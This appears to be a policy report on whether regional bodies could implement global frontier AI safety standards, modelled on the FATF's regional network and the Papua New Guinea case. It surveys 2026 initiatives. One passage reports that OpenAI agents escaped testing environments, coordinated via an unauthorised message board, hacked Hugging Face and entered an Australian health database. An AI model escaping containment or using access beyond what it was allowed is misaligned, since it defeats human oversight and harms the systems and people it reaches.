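# Regional bodies and the implementation of international AI safety standards

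## How global standards are carried out by regional bodies

Some international organisations write one standard for the whole world and leave much of the work of applying it to regional bodies (groups of states from one part of the world). Arrangements like this exist for money laundering, shipping, nuclear material and public health. Proposals for international rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) often borrow from these older fields.

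In a recent example from the field of money laundering, a team of assessors visited Papua New Guinea from 2 to 13 October 2023 to judge how well it met the 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG) ran the assessment. It is one of nine autonomous regional bodies that apply the FATF's standards to their own members, and Papua New Guinea belongs to it but not to the FATF. Six of the seven assessors came from government agencies and central banks in the Philippines, Tonga, Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia and Japan, and one from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The resulting report, the APG's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), rated the country non-compliant on two recommendations and only partially compliant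 on 21. On 13 February 2026 the FATF put Papua New Guinea on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, and the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) gives the seven-point plan that the country must now complete with both bodies. Papua New Guinea was not among the four countries that the FATF took off the list on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

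### Five functions

That case involves five jobs: setting the standard, interpreting it, checking compliance, giving technical help and enforcing it. Several organisations share these jobs, though one could do them all.

The FATF adopted its *High-Level Principles* in October 2012 to govern its dealings with the regional bodies. They reserve to the FATF the roles of "only standard-setting body" and "guardian and arbiter" of how others apply the text. The second role involves interpreting the standard, which is easy to overlook because so much interpretation happens during assessments. The APG's assessors, for instance, found that Papua New Guinea's agencies did not coordinate against terrorist financing, but gave that gap less weight because the risk of terrorist financing there was low. Another team might have weighed it differently, so the FATF reviews regional reports before they become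 final. When the Eurasian Group (EAG), another of the nine bodies, adopted a follow-up report on Turkmenistan in May 2026, publication had to wait for the FATF's "quality and consistency review", according to the EAG's *On publication of the 3rd Follow-up report of Turkmenistan* (2026).

The APG was responsible for checking Papua New Guinea through a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries review a country and the members of the assessing body then adopt the review. The assessors found that the police and the public prosecutor lacked skilled people, so the country needs technical help, which can be training, expert staff, equipment or money. The regional bodies can identify and coordinate such needs. The FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* also calls on the IMF, the World Bank and the United Nations.

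Enforcement is also divided, with the FATF deciding who goes on the grey list and governments and banks imposing the consequences. The FATF has no power to fine anyone, and it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed countries. It encourages governments to consider the listing when they judge risk. Newsroom America reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American institutions to consider the FATF's stance when they review their own procedures. The FATF previously had Papua New Guinea under review from February 2014 to June 2016, during which the country passed a new money-laundering law. Kabuni points out in *How should Papua New Guinea respond to its latest greylisting?* that the country is back on the list a decade after its removal. The pressure seems to have improved legislation more than its enforcement by the police and courts.

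### Four ways to link the two levels

In the simplest arrangement, the global and regional bodies are part of the same organisation. The World Health Organization, for example, has six regional offices, each of which works with the member states in its region.

A standard-setter can instead recognise autonomous bodies, as the FATF does. The FATF describes these bodies as "free-standing organisations" and says there is no hierarchy between them and itself.

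In a third arrangement, the regional authority has its own binding law. Under the Euratom Treaty, European Commission inspectors check civil nuclear material in European Union countries. They work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies worldwide that states do not divert such material to weapons.

Lastly, states that carry out inspections can agree to do them in the same way. In port state control, for example, a region's maritime authorities board foreign ships in their harbours, check them against global conventions and detain the dangerous ones.

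A global body's options when a region departs from its standards depend on where the regional body gets its authority. The head of an organisation can at least try to instruct a regional office. A standard-setter can refuse to endorse an autonomous body's report. The global body must rely mostly on persuasion when dealing with a regional authority that has its own treaty and courts, or with a group of port authorities acting under national law.

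### Delegation and orchestration

Political scientists usually analyse this kind of arrangement using principal-agent theory. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply it to states, the principals that delegate work, and international organisations, the agents that do it. They argue that states control these organisations to varying degrees, and that the organisations are neither out of control nor without interests of their own. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015), Abbott, Genschel and colleagues use that book's definition of delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". Because the grant is conditional, the principal can also withdraw it.

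A principal gives up some control because the agent has something the principal lacks, such as expertise, access to the people the principal wants to reach, or a reputation for independence. Tightening control would destroy that reputation. States accept IAEA inspectors on their territory, for example, only as long as the agency does not appear to serve another state.

A principal also loses control when it cannot see what its agent is doing or cannot easily replace it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of cities that hired private firms to run their water supply from the 1980s on. Many of the firms skimped on maintenance despite their contracts, and many of the cities eventually took the service back. The FATF would find it harder to replace its Asia/Pacific group, because it has no second group to turn to and would struggle to assess the region's members with its own staff. Abbott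 and colleagues argue that when agents are this scarce, the threat to withdraw authority is no longer believable, and an arrangement that is delegation on paper does not work as delegation in practice.

They call the alternative orchestration. An orchestrator has no formal authority over the intermediary it works through. It looks for a body that already shares its goal, offers it money, guidance or public endorsement, and gains some influence by attaching conditions to that support. The same four scholars also edited a book of case studies, *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). The book came from a project that the European University Institute's Global Governance Programme describes as meant to supplement the delegation model.

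Delegated agents are usually able to do the job, so delegation tends to fail when they are unwilling. Orchestration tends to fail when intermediaries share the goal but can't achieve it. After the war in Kosovo, for example, foreign donors who hoped to reconcile the ethnic groups worked through multi-ethnic charities that fully shared their aim. These charities had little influence because both sides despised them for refusing to take sides.

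On this scale, the FATF's network is closer to orchestration than its official language suggests. The FATF cannot command the APG, but it has stronger tools than most orchestrators because it reviews regional reports and controls the grey list. The APG also answers to its own members, who adopt the reports on one another at their annual meeting. Abbott and colleagues mention this problem of multiple principals only in passing, but it may be the central problem for regional bodies.

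Their article also suggests a reason to keep enforcement at the global level. They argue that orchestration tends to break down when intermediaries must take a serious risk of loss for the orchestrator. Punishing a neighbour and trading partner arguably carries that risk. In Papua New Guinea's case, the regional body did the checking and the global body did the listing, which fits this reasoning, though one case cannot establish it.

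### The case for and against a regional level

The best figures on regional bodies concern their reach. According to the World Bank's *Preventing Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, the FATF had published evaluations of 119 jurisdictions by November 2021. Of these, 30 were FATF members and 89, mostly developing countries, belonged to regional bodies. The FATF (2026) says its whole network now includes more than 200 jurisdictions.

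Local knowledge is another good argument for regional bodies. About 80 per cent of adults in Papua New Guinea have no access to a formal bank, and much of the dirty money there comes from corruption and illegal logging. An assessor from Tonga's central bank or a reviewer from Fiji's probably understands such an economy better than an official from Paris would. But regional assessors can still miss local facts. The APG's report said that Papua New Guinea had prosecuted two money-laundering cases since 2008. Devpolicy's *Will PNG be on the anti-money laundering grey list?* (2025) drew on a search of an online archive of Pacific legal materials and concluded that the true figure was higher.

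Abbott and colleagues observe that voluntary collaborators are nearly always cheaper for the governor than paid agents. But much of this saving comes from shifting costs to others, in this case the governments that lend their officials as assessors, so the argument from cost is weaker than it looks.

A powerful neighbour can affect both a regional body's legitimacy and its risk of capture. States accept help more readily from an independent institution than from a former colonial power or the strongest country in the region. Australia, the strongest country in the region, governed Papua New Guinea until 1975. It also hosts the APG's secretariat in Sydney and has a direct interest in the findings, since the assessors noted frequent claims that Papua New Guinean officials and politicians buy property in Australia with corrupt earnings. No Australian agency supplied an assessor, which made the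 report easier for Papua New Guinea to accept, whether or not the APG intended this. Nothing in the case suggests that Australia bent the findings. Still, one strong member can have much more influence in a small regional body than in a global one, through money, staff or the other members' wish to stay on good terms with it.

The FATF takes the objection about uneven quality most seriously. Nine bodies applying one text will come to apply it differently unless someone corrects them, and the FATF's mandate gives it a part in keeping evaluations consistent. Correction takes time, which adds to the last objection, delay. Eleven months passed between the assessors' visit to Papua New Guinea and the adoption of their report, and another 17 passed before the country was grey-listed. The regional level was not responsible for all of that delay, because the APG had finished its evaluation before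 the 17-month wait began.

### What a frontier AI safety standard would contain

Proposals for AI governance have drawn on these precedents for several years. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance, and named the FATF among its models. Microsoft, which would itself be subject to such rules, treats the "consistent implementation" of common standards in *Global Governance* (2024) as a function that AI governance shares with aviation, nuclear energy and finance. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists how much a central body should do itself as an open question, with orchestration of many other organisations as one possible answer.

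The standard would need four main parts. The first is capability tests, which testers use to check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers typically give the model tools, try to get past its refusals, and compare the results with what people can do without the model.

Risk thresholds, set in advance, require a developer to add protections, delay the release or stop training once test results show that a model has reached a given level of capability. Without a threshold, nobody is obliged to act on a worrying result.

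The safeguards Ho and colleagues mention include training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, and measures against misuse and against theft of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system). Theft matters because anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

Incident reporting covers what goes wrong after release. The standard has to specify which events must be reported, by whom, to whom and how quickly.

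One lesson from Papua New Guinea that applies directly to AI is that regional reviews can be too slow. The country was grey-listed 28 months after the assessors' visit. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A regional AI review that took as long would assess systems that few people still used.

A country can also have the required rules without getting results. Since 2013 the FATF has rated both whether a country has the required laws and institutions and whether they are effective. Papua New Guinea's financial intelligence unit, the office that analyses reports of suspicious transactions, earned the top rating for how it was set up. The assessors judged its analysis to be of good quality, but the police made very little use of it. A government could likewise require capability tests for an AI model by law, pay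 a competent institute to run them, and then release the model regardless of the results.

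## AI safety standards and regional AI bodies at the end of 2026

No international agreement yet sets out capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and reporting duties in a form an assessor could use to check a country's compliance. Governments have produced a network of testing institutes, two political declarations, a UN forum with its own scientific panel, and a new organisation in Shanghai. Most of this has taken shape since mid-2025. A regional body that wanted to apply a global standard now would have to choose among several unfinished ones, and its members would probably disagree about which to use.

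### The International Network

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten governments and the European Union (EU) agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government, whatever its official name. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network).

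The International Network's mandate is technical. Its members do research together, compare their methods of testing models, try to agree on how to interpret the results, and share what they learn with countries that have no institute. They have also tested models jointly. This work is not based on a treaty. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model or make a member government act on a bad test result, and it has no procedure for rating countries like the one the APG used to rate Papua New Guinea.

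The International Network's usefulness therefore depends on what each institute can do in its own country, which is uncertain for the American one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the US government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before its release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a consultative role. The American institute in the International Network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. It has its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether these would connect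 with the new scheme. If they don't, the center may know less about new models than other parts of the US government do, and would have less to share with the network.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Comparing tests leaves open what should happen when a model does badly on one. A group of national leaders took up that question in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the worst of them, drawing on a brief by the UN's scientific panel. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Australia's prime minister later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

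On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 signatures, from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They ask "governments and regional organisations" to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions can get expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

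The request to regional organisations comes closer than anything else in these texts to the division of labour in the FATF's network. But only one of the signatories, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission, leads a regional organisation. Nobody signed for the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so the leaders were asking for work from bodies that had not agreed to do it. They also did not say which standards the regional bodies should coordinate, or who would settle a disagreement between two regions about how to interpret a standard.

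The request to companies has a similar gap, because a developer can choose to adopt a testing protocol, but only a government can require testing from developers that don't want to do it. The leaders set no thresholds, deadline or budget, and they agreed only to "explore" the institution. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though the text remains open for endorsement.

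Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies agreed on a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. The governments are those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

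The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. It would focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over the models. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and risk assessments. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels.

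The declaration's language on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and reporting them quickly, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not say how serious an incident has to be before a developer should report it, or how soon the report is due. Developers support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The document also contains no risk thresholds, so a developer could release a model that did alarmingly well on a test of hacking skills without breaking any commitment in the declaration.

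More importantly for regional bodies, the declaration says companies are to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The common framework may bring those standards closer together, but each national authority would still decide what they mean in its country. No single body would be guardian and arbiter of the standards, to use the terms of the FATF's principles. The declaration mentions regions only once, where the signatories recognise that the International Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. This recognition is useful to the Network but brings no new powers or money.

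Only five countries signed both texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Together, the two lists cover 24 countries and most of the International Network. Of its ten founding members, only South Korea and the United States signed neither. The signatories include a fairly coherent group of middle-sized powers that want common standards and have some capacity to test against them, but most of the companies they want to test are in the United States.

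### The United Nations process

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, launched on 25 September 2025, has the widest membership. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* lists its subjects as the safe development of AI, gaps in developing countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. All 193 member states could attend the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

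Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments' priorities matter for any regional arrangement because governments join regional bodies and pay for them. Before accepting inspections, many will want to know what training and equipment they would receive. The FATF's regional bodies faced less of this problem because a country that stayed out risked trouble with foreign banks.

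The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the Dialogue may not continue after that.

Its companion, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a three-year mandate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 members come from all five UN regional groups. The panel's first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence is clear. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably helps the panel stay acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, but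 it also means that the panel will not turn the evidence into a standard itself.

At the Bridgetown summit in late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within twelve months on how to manage the risks of AI, in an arrangement open to every part of the world (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). On 24 November he told the Security Council that this would involve common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, the safeguards that those risks require, and "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

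This is the closest thing to an outline of a global standard. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor. The only session of the Dialogue now planned will take place about halfway through the year he allowed.

Participants in a July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise had a more modest role in mind for the UN. One speaker compared it to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. This is very close to what Abbott and colleagues call orchestration. Both depend on institutions that can already do the work, which is a weakness because few regional bodies can yet test a frontier model.

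### The disagreement over global governance

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards, or who should set them. The disagreement over who should set safeguards became public on 23 September 2026, when France, as Security Council president, held the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

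Two heads of AI companies spoke in favour of controls, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to establish common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse, and to work out how to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that humanity could lose control of the future to AI.

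The United States rejected new institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken the same position in February at a summit in New Delhi, where he recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

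In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, set out the positive side of the American position. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that governments should approach AI mainly as an opportunity and that countries should aim for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, in partnership with other market economies. He spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement there on AI and opportunity.

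The United States cooperates on AI and accepts some coordination on safety. The Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents, and American developers already let a government institute test their models. But Washington refuses to accept a standing international body with authority over American developers. Although a standard-setter like the FATF has no formal authority over companies or states, it would be hard to persuade this administration that the difference is important, because the FATF's grey list affects even countries that never joined.

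China supports global governance in principle but objects to much of what Western governments mean by it. On 24 November its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also warned against stretching the concept of national security too far and against putting up technological barriers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

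He had gone into more detail at the September meeting. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a short report in a Chinese business paper, reports that he said every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides will split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for more open-source development. His warning about split standards deserves serious attention whatever its motive, since two sets of capability tests would give regional bodies two standards to apply. But encouraging open release is hard to reconcile with safeguards against the theft of a model's parameters, because those safeguards protect nothing once the developer has published the parameters.

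China has founded its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the body in Shanghai. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan are among the founders, and Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) calls the founding agreement a treaty. This gives the organisation a firmer legal basis than the International Network, the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, none of which rests on a treaty.

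The organisation's stated aims, however, contain nothing that an assessor could check. Several participants in the July meeting at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. These participants may be underrating it, because China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own capability and catch up, and governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations. One participant remarked that China has so far helped other countries more through free models than through diplomacy, which suggests that the organisation could gain influence by providing such models.

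The camps overlap more than their speeches suggest. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, then signed the Shanghai agreement in July and the Call for Control in September. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica and supported the Call for Control three months later. Governments seem willing to sign almost any agreement that preserves their options, which is encouraging for cooperation but makes a signature weak evidence of what a country would implement.

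Britain hopes to bring the two big powers together through the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. At the September meeting Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said that Britain wanted a single set of global standards. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He named four principles: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI is kept away from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

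The details are still to come. A foreign office minister told MPs on 27 November that the government would give its full priorities after Miami (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The G20's advantage over the Paris group is its membership, which includes the United States and China, as well as the EU and the African Union in their own right. There is also a partial precedent in the FATF, which a summit of the G7, a smaller group of rich countries, created without a treaty in 1989. But the G20 works by consensus, and one member has said repeatedly that it does not want new global structures. Britain's best chance may be to present the compact as a set of testing methods that national institutes apply, without creating a new body.

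### What regional bodies can offer

The UN panel's report found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. Most regional bodies will therefore have few or no frontier developers on their territory. Their members buy frontier AI, host data centres or, like Australia, have been victims of an incident. A regional body can still help them decide which models to allow in hospitals and power grids, and help them report what goes wrong, but it is in a much weaker position to judge whether a developer in California should have stopped a training run.

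#### ASEAN

ASEAN's leaders announced an ASEAN AI Safety Network on 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, had proposed it and offered to host its secretariat. It is unclear whether the secretariat has opened, or what staff and budget it would have.

The legal basis of ASEAN's new AI safety network is a political declaration. ASEAN takes decisions by consultation and consensus, and its members hold firmly to non-interference in one another's affairs, so the network will have no authority to inspect or penalise them. ASEAN's earlier *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which digital ministers issued in 2024 and extended to generative AI the next year, is also voluntary and mainly helps organisations that want to use AI responsibly. It deals with fairness, transparency and accountability far more than with biological weapons or loss of control.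 The word "safety" in the network's name suggests a broader agenda, but there is little other evidence of one so far.

The ASEAN network would have to rely on its members for testing, especially Singapore, whose institute is the only Southeast Asian founder of the International Network. Singapore's membership gives ASEAN direct access to the best testing methods available, but it also makes ASEAN depend on one rich member, similar to the Asia/Pacific Group's reliance on Australia.

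ASEAN's members have already taken different positions at the global level. Singapore was the only one to sign the Call for Control, and none signed the Paris Declaration. Indonesia and Laos helped found the Shanghai organisation. A body that needs consensus among these members will find it easier to share information than to choose a standard.

#### The African Union

The African Union's executive council, made up of ministers from its 55 member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is mainly a plan for development, covering the use of AI in farming, health, education and public services, along with skills, data, computing power and investment. The main risks it considers are bias, lost jobs, disinformation and harm to African languages and cultures. A minister whose country has unreliable electricity and few data centres could reasonably regard these as more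 pressing than a model that evades its developer's control, although attacks like the one on Hugging Face can also affect poorer countries.

A strategy is not binding, and the African Union can make binding rules only through a treaty that its members ratify, which takes a long time. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in Malabo in 2014, took effect only in 2023, after enough countries had ratified it. Large language models developed from their beginnings to the first version of ChatGPT in less time. A binding African treaty on frontier AI is therefore not realistic on any relevant timescale, and regional work will have to rely on national laws and voluntary agreements.

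The African Union's commission in Addis Ababa coordinates the strategy, and raising money for it is one of the plan's first tasks. The commission has no laboratory for testing frontier models. Kenya, the only African founder of the International Network, is the most likely source of expertise in testing them.

Since 2003, members of the African Peer Review Mechanism have volunteered to let other African states review how they are governed. No one has extended this to AI models, but officials who have been through it would find mutual evaluation familiar. African governments have also begun to take part individually in diplomacy on frontier risks. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. The African Union's G20 seat gives it a say in Britain's compact, if it chooses to put AI safety ahead of its many other priorities there.

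#### The Nordic and Baltic countries

Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden have cooperated as the Nordic-Baltic Eight since the 1990s. The group has no founding treaty or secretariat, and one member coordinates its work each year. The five Nordic countries have a more formal organisation, the Nordic Council of Ministers, with offices in Copenhagen and a common budget. The Council includes the Baltic states in its work on digital policy and supports New Nordics AI, a centre that encourages companies and public bodies to adopt AI responsibly.

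The Nordic-Baltic region's institutions focus on AI adoption, as those of some other regions do, but its diplomacy sets it apart. The leaders of six of its eight countries signed the Call for Control, a far higher proportion than in any other region. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatures, and those of Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia also signed. The region has so far contributed to frontier safety by asking for global institutions, and it has built none of its own.

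The eight Nordic and Baltic countries may not need their own AI inspectorate. Six belong to the EU, and the other two, Norway and Iceland, adopt much of its single-market law through the European Economic Area. Whatever binding rules the eight apply to frontier models will come mainly from Brussels, and a separate inspectorate would duplicate them. None of the eight was a founder of the International Network in its own right. A small group of wealthy, like-minded countries could do a good job of pooling a few testers and lending them to others.

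#### A region with both great powers in it

The United States and China both belong to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional forum that China chaired in 2026, but its agenda has been commercial. According to Tanner and colleagues, the programme for its digital meetings in Shanghai in July offered sessions on AI literacy, data for growth and AI in industry. Testing frontier models was not among the topics, and APEC's commitments are voluntary.

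### Who performs the five functions

Unlike these bodies, the EU already has binding law on the most capable general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate such models and penalise their providers. The Commission interprets the act day to day, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its meaning. However, the EU recently postponed the act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note, although rules on transparency took effect in August 2026.

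Within its territory, the EU sets, interprets and enforces its own standard, checks compliance with it, and has some capacity to give technical help. Unlike the APG, which applies the FATF's text and can refer hard questions of interpretation back to the FATF, the Commission has no equivalent text to apply and nobody to refer questions to. If a global standard appeared, the EU would be the regional body best able to implement it, but it would also have the most existing law to reconcile with it.

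The table shows which of the five functions the main bodies perform. Several bodies offer or promise technical help on a small scale, but nobody worldwide performs the other four functions.

| Body | Sets the standard | Interprets it | Checks compliance | Gives technical help | Enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | No, but compares and develops test methods | No | No, but tests models jointly | Some, by sharing methods | No |
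| Paris Declaration signatories | Promise a common framework | Left to national authorities | Left to national authorities and independent evaluators | Promise a public repository | Left to national authorities |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | No | No | No | Shared evidence | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | No | No | Promised | No |
| European Union | Yes, for its own market | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
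| ASEAN | Voluntary guidance only | No | No | Unclear until its network is running | No |
| African Union | A strategy, with no binding rules | No | No | Planned | No |
| Nordic-Baltic cooperation | No | No | No | Some, for adopting AI | No |
| **Any body, worldwide** | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | **Nobody** | **In part** | **Nobody** |

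## Deciding what stays global and what regions may do

Since nobody performs most of these functions worldwide for frontier AI, governments can still choose which ones to keep at the global level. The FATF recorded its own choice in its High-Level Principles of 2012, updated in 2019. It describes them as a list of rights and obligations for itself and the regional bodies, and calls both "interdependent partners".

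### The FATF's division of labour

The regional bodies evaluate countries, as in Papua New Guinea's case, while the FATF alone sets the standard, interprets it and controls the grey list. Regional bodies attend FATF meetings as associate members and can argue about draft recommendations there, but they cannot adopt their own versions.

The principles' statement that there is "no organisational hierarchy" between the two levels is consistent with this, because the FATF has authority over the text and its application but not over the organisations themselves. It can tell the Asia/Pacific Group that its assessors have misread the recommendation on checking customers' identities, but it cannot appoint the group's executive secretary or set its budget.

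Control over interpretation matters as much as control over wording. The FATF's recommendations require countries to ensure that authorities can identify a company's "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls it. If each of the nine regional bodies could decide for itself how much control makes someone an owner, they would soon be applying nine different standards under the same wording. As one condition of recognition, the FATF therefore requires a regional body to endorse its standards as the FATF interprets them.

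A regional body also needs at least six members, a written mandate, a secretariat, and core funding from its members. In a group of three, two neighbours would judge each country and then be judged themselves, so a minimum size makes private deals to be lenient a little harder. A secretariat keeps evaluations going when governments change. Core funding from members shows that they want the body to exist and limits its dependence on outside donors. It does not stop one rich member from paying far more than the others.

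The conditions do not prescribe a legal form. The Eurasian Group is based on an agreement between states. The European body, Moneyval, is a committee of the Council of Europe, and the West African one is an institution of ECOWAS, the regional economic community. The Asia/Pacific Group has no treaty. A standard-setter for AI could also leave the legal form open, which would let it work with whatever organisation a region already has.

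Few of the regional AI bodies would qualify today, however, because they lack a secretariat or assured funding, and there is no global standard on frontier AI for them to endorse.

### A shared brand in place of command

Because the FATF cannot give orders to the nine independent organisations, the principles rely heavily on reputation to secure compliance. The principles treat the "FATF brand" as a common interest of the whole network because one body's failure can damage the others.

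A bank in Frankfurt assessing the risk of a customer from Fiji will probably trust Fiji's evaluation about as much as any other that uses the FATF's method and ratings, whichever body carried it out. A regional body gains this trust from its relationship with the FATF. If banks thought that the Asia/Pacific Group gave good ratings too easily, honest countries in the region would lose the benefit of theirs, and the other regional bodies might also come under suspicion. In their mandate for the FATF, ministers therefore committed to ensuring that every body in the network follows the shared principles and holds its members to account.

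Reputation is a limited check on leniency, because a lenient report harms the whole network's reputation but benefits only one country. Each regional body is therefore somewhat tempted to be lenient with its own members and rely on the other bodies to protect that reputation. The FATF can refuse to approve a bad report, but it could not easily replace the body that wrote it.

Nobody in AI has a brand like this to protect. The International Network could develop one if hospitals, insurers or government buyers began to ask whether an institute in the network had tested a model by the common method. Regional bodies would have little reason to protect a label that no buyer asks for.

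### The World Health Organization's elected regional directors

Formally, the World Health Organization (WHO) has the hierarchy that the FATF lacks. Its constitution makes each regional organisation "an integral part" of the WHO and puts the regional office under the general authority of the director-general in Geneva. But it also has the WHO's executive board appoint each regional director in agreement with a committee of the region's member states. In practice, these states hold an election and the board appoints the winner. A regional director who wants a second term therefore needs the support of the region's health ministers much more than that of the director-general.

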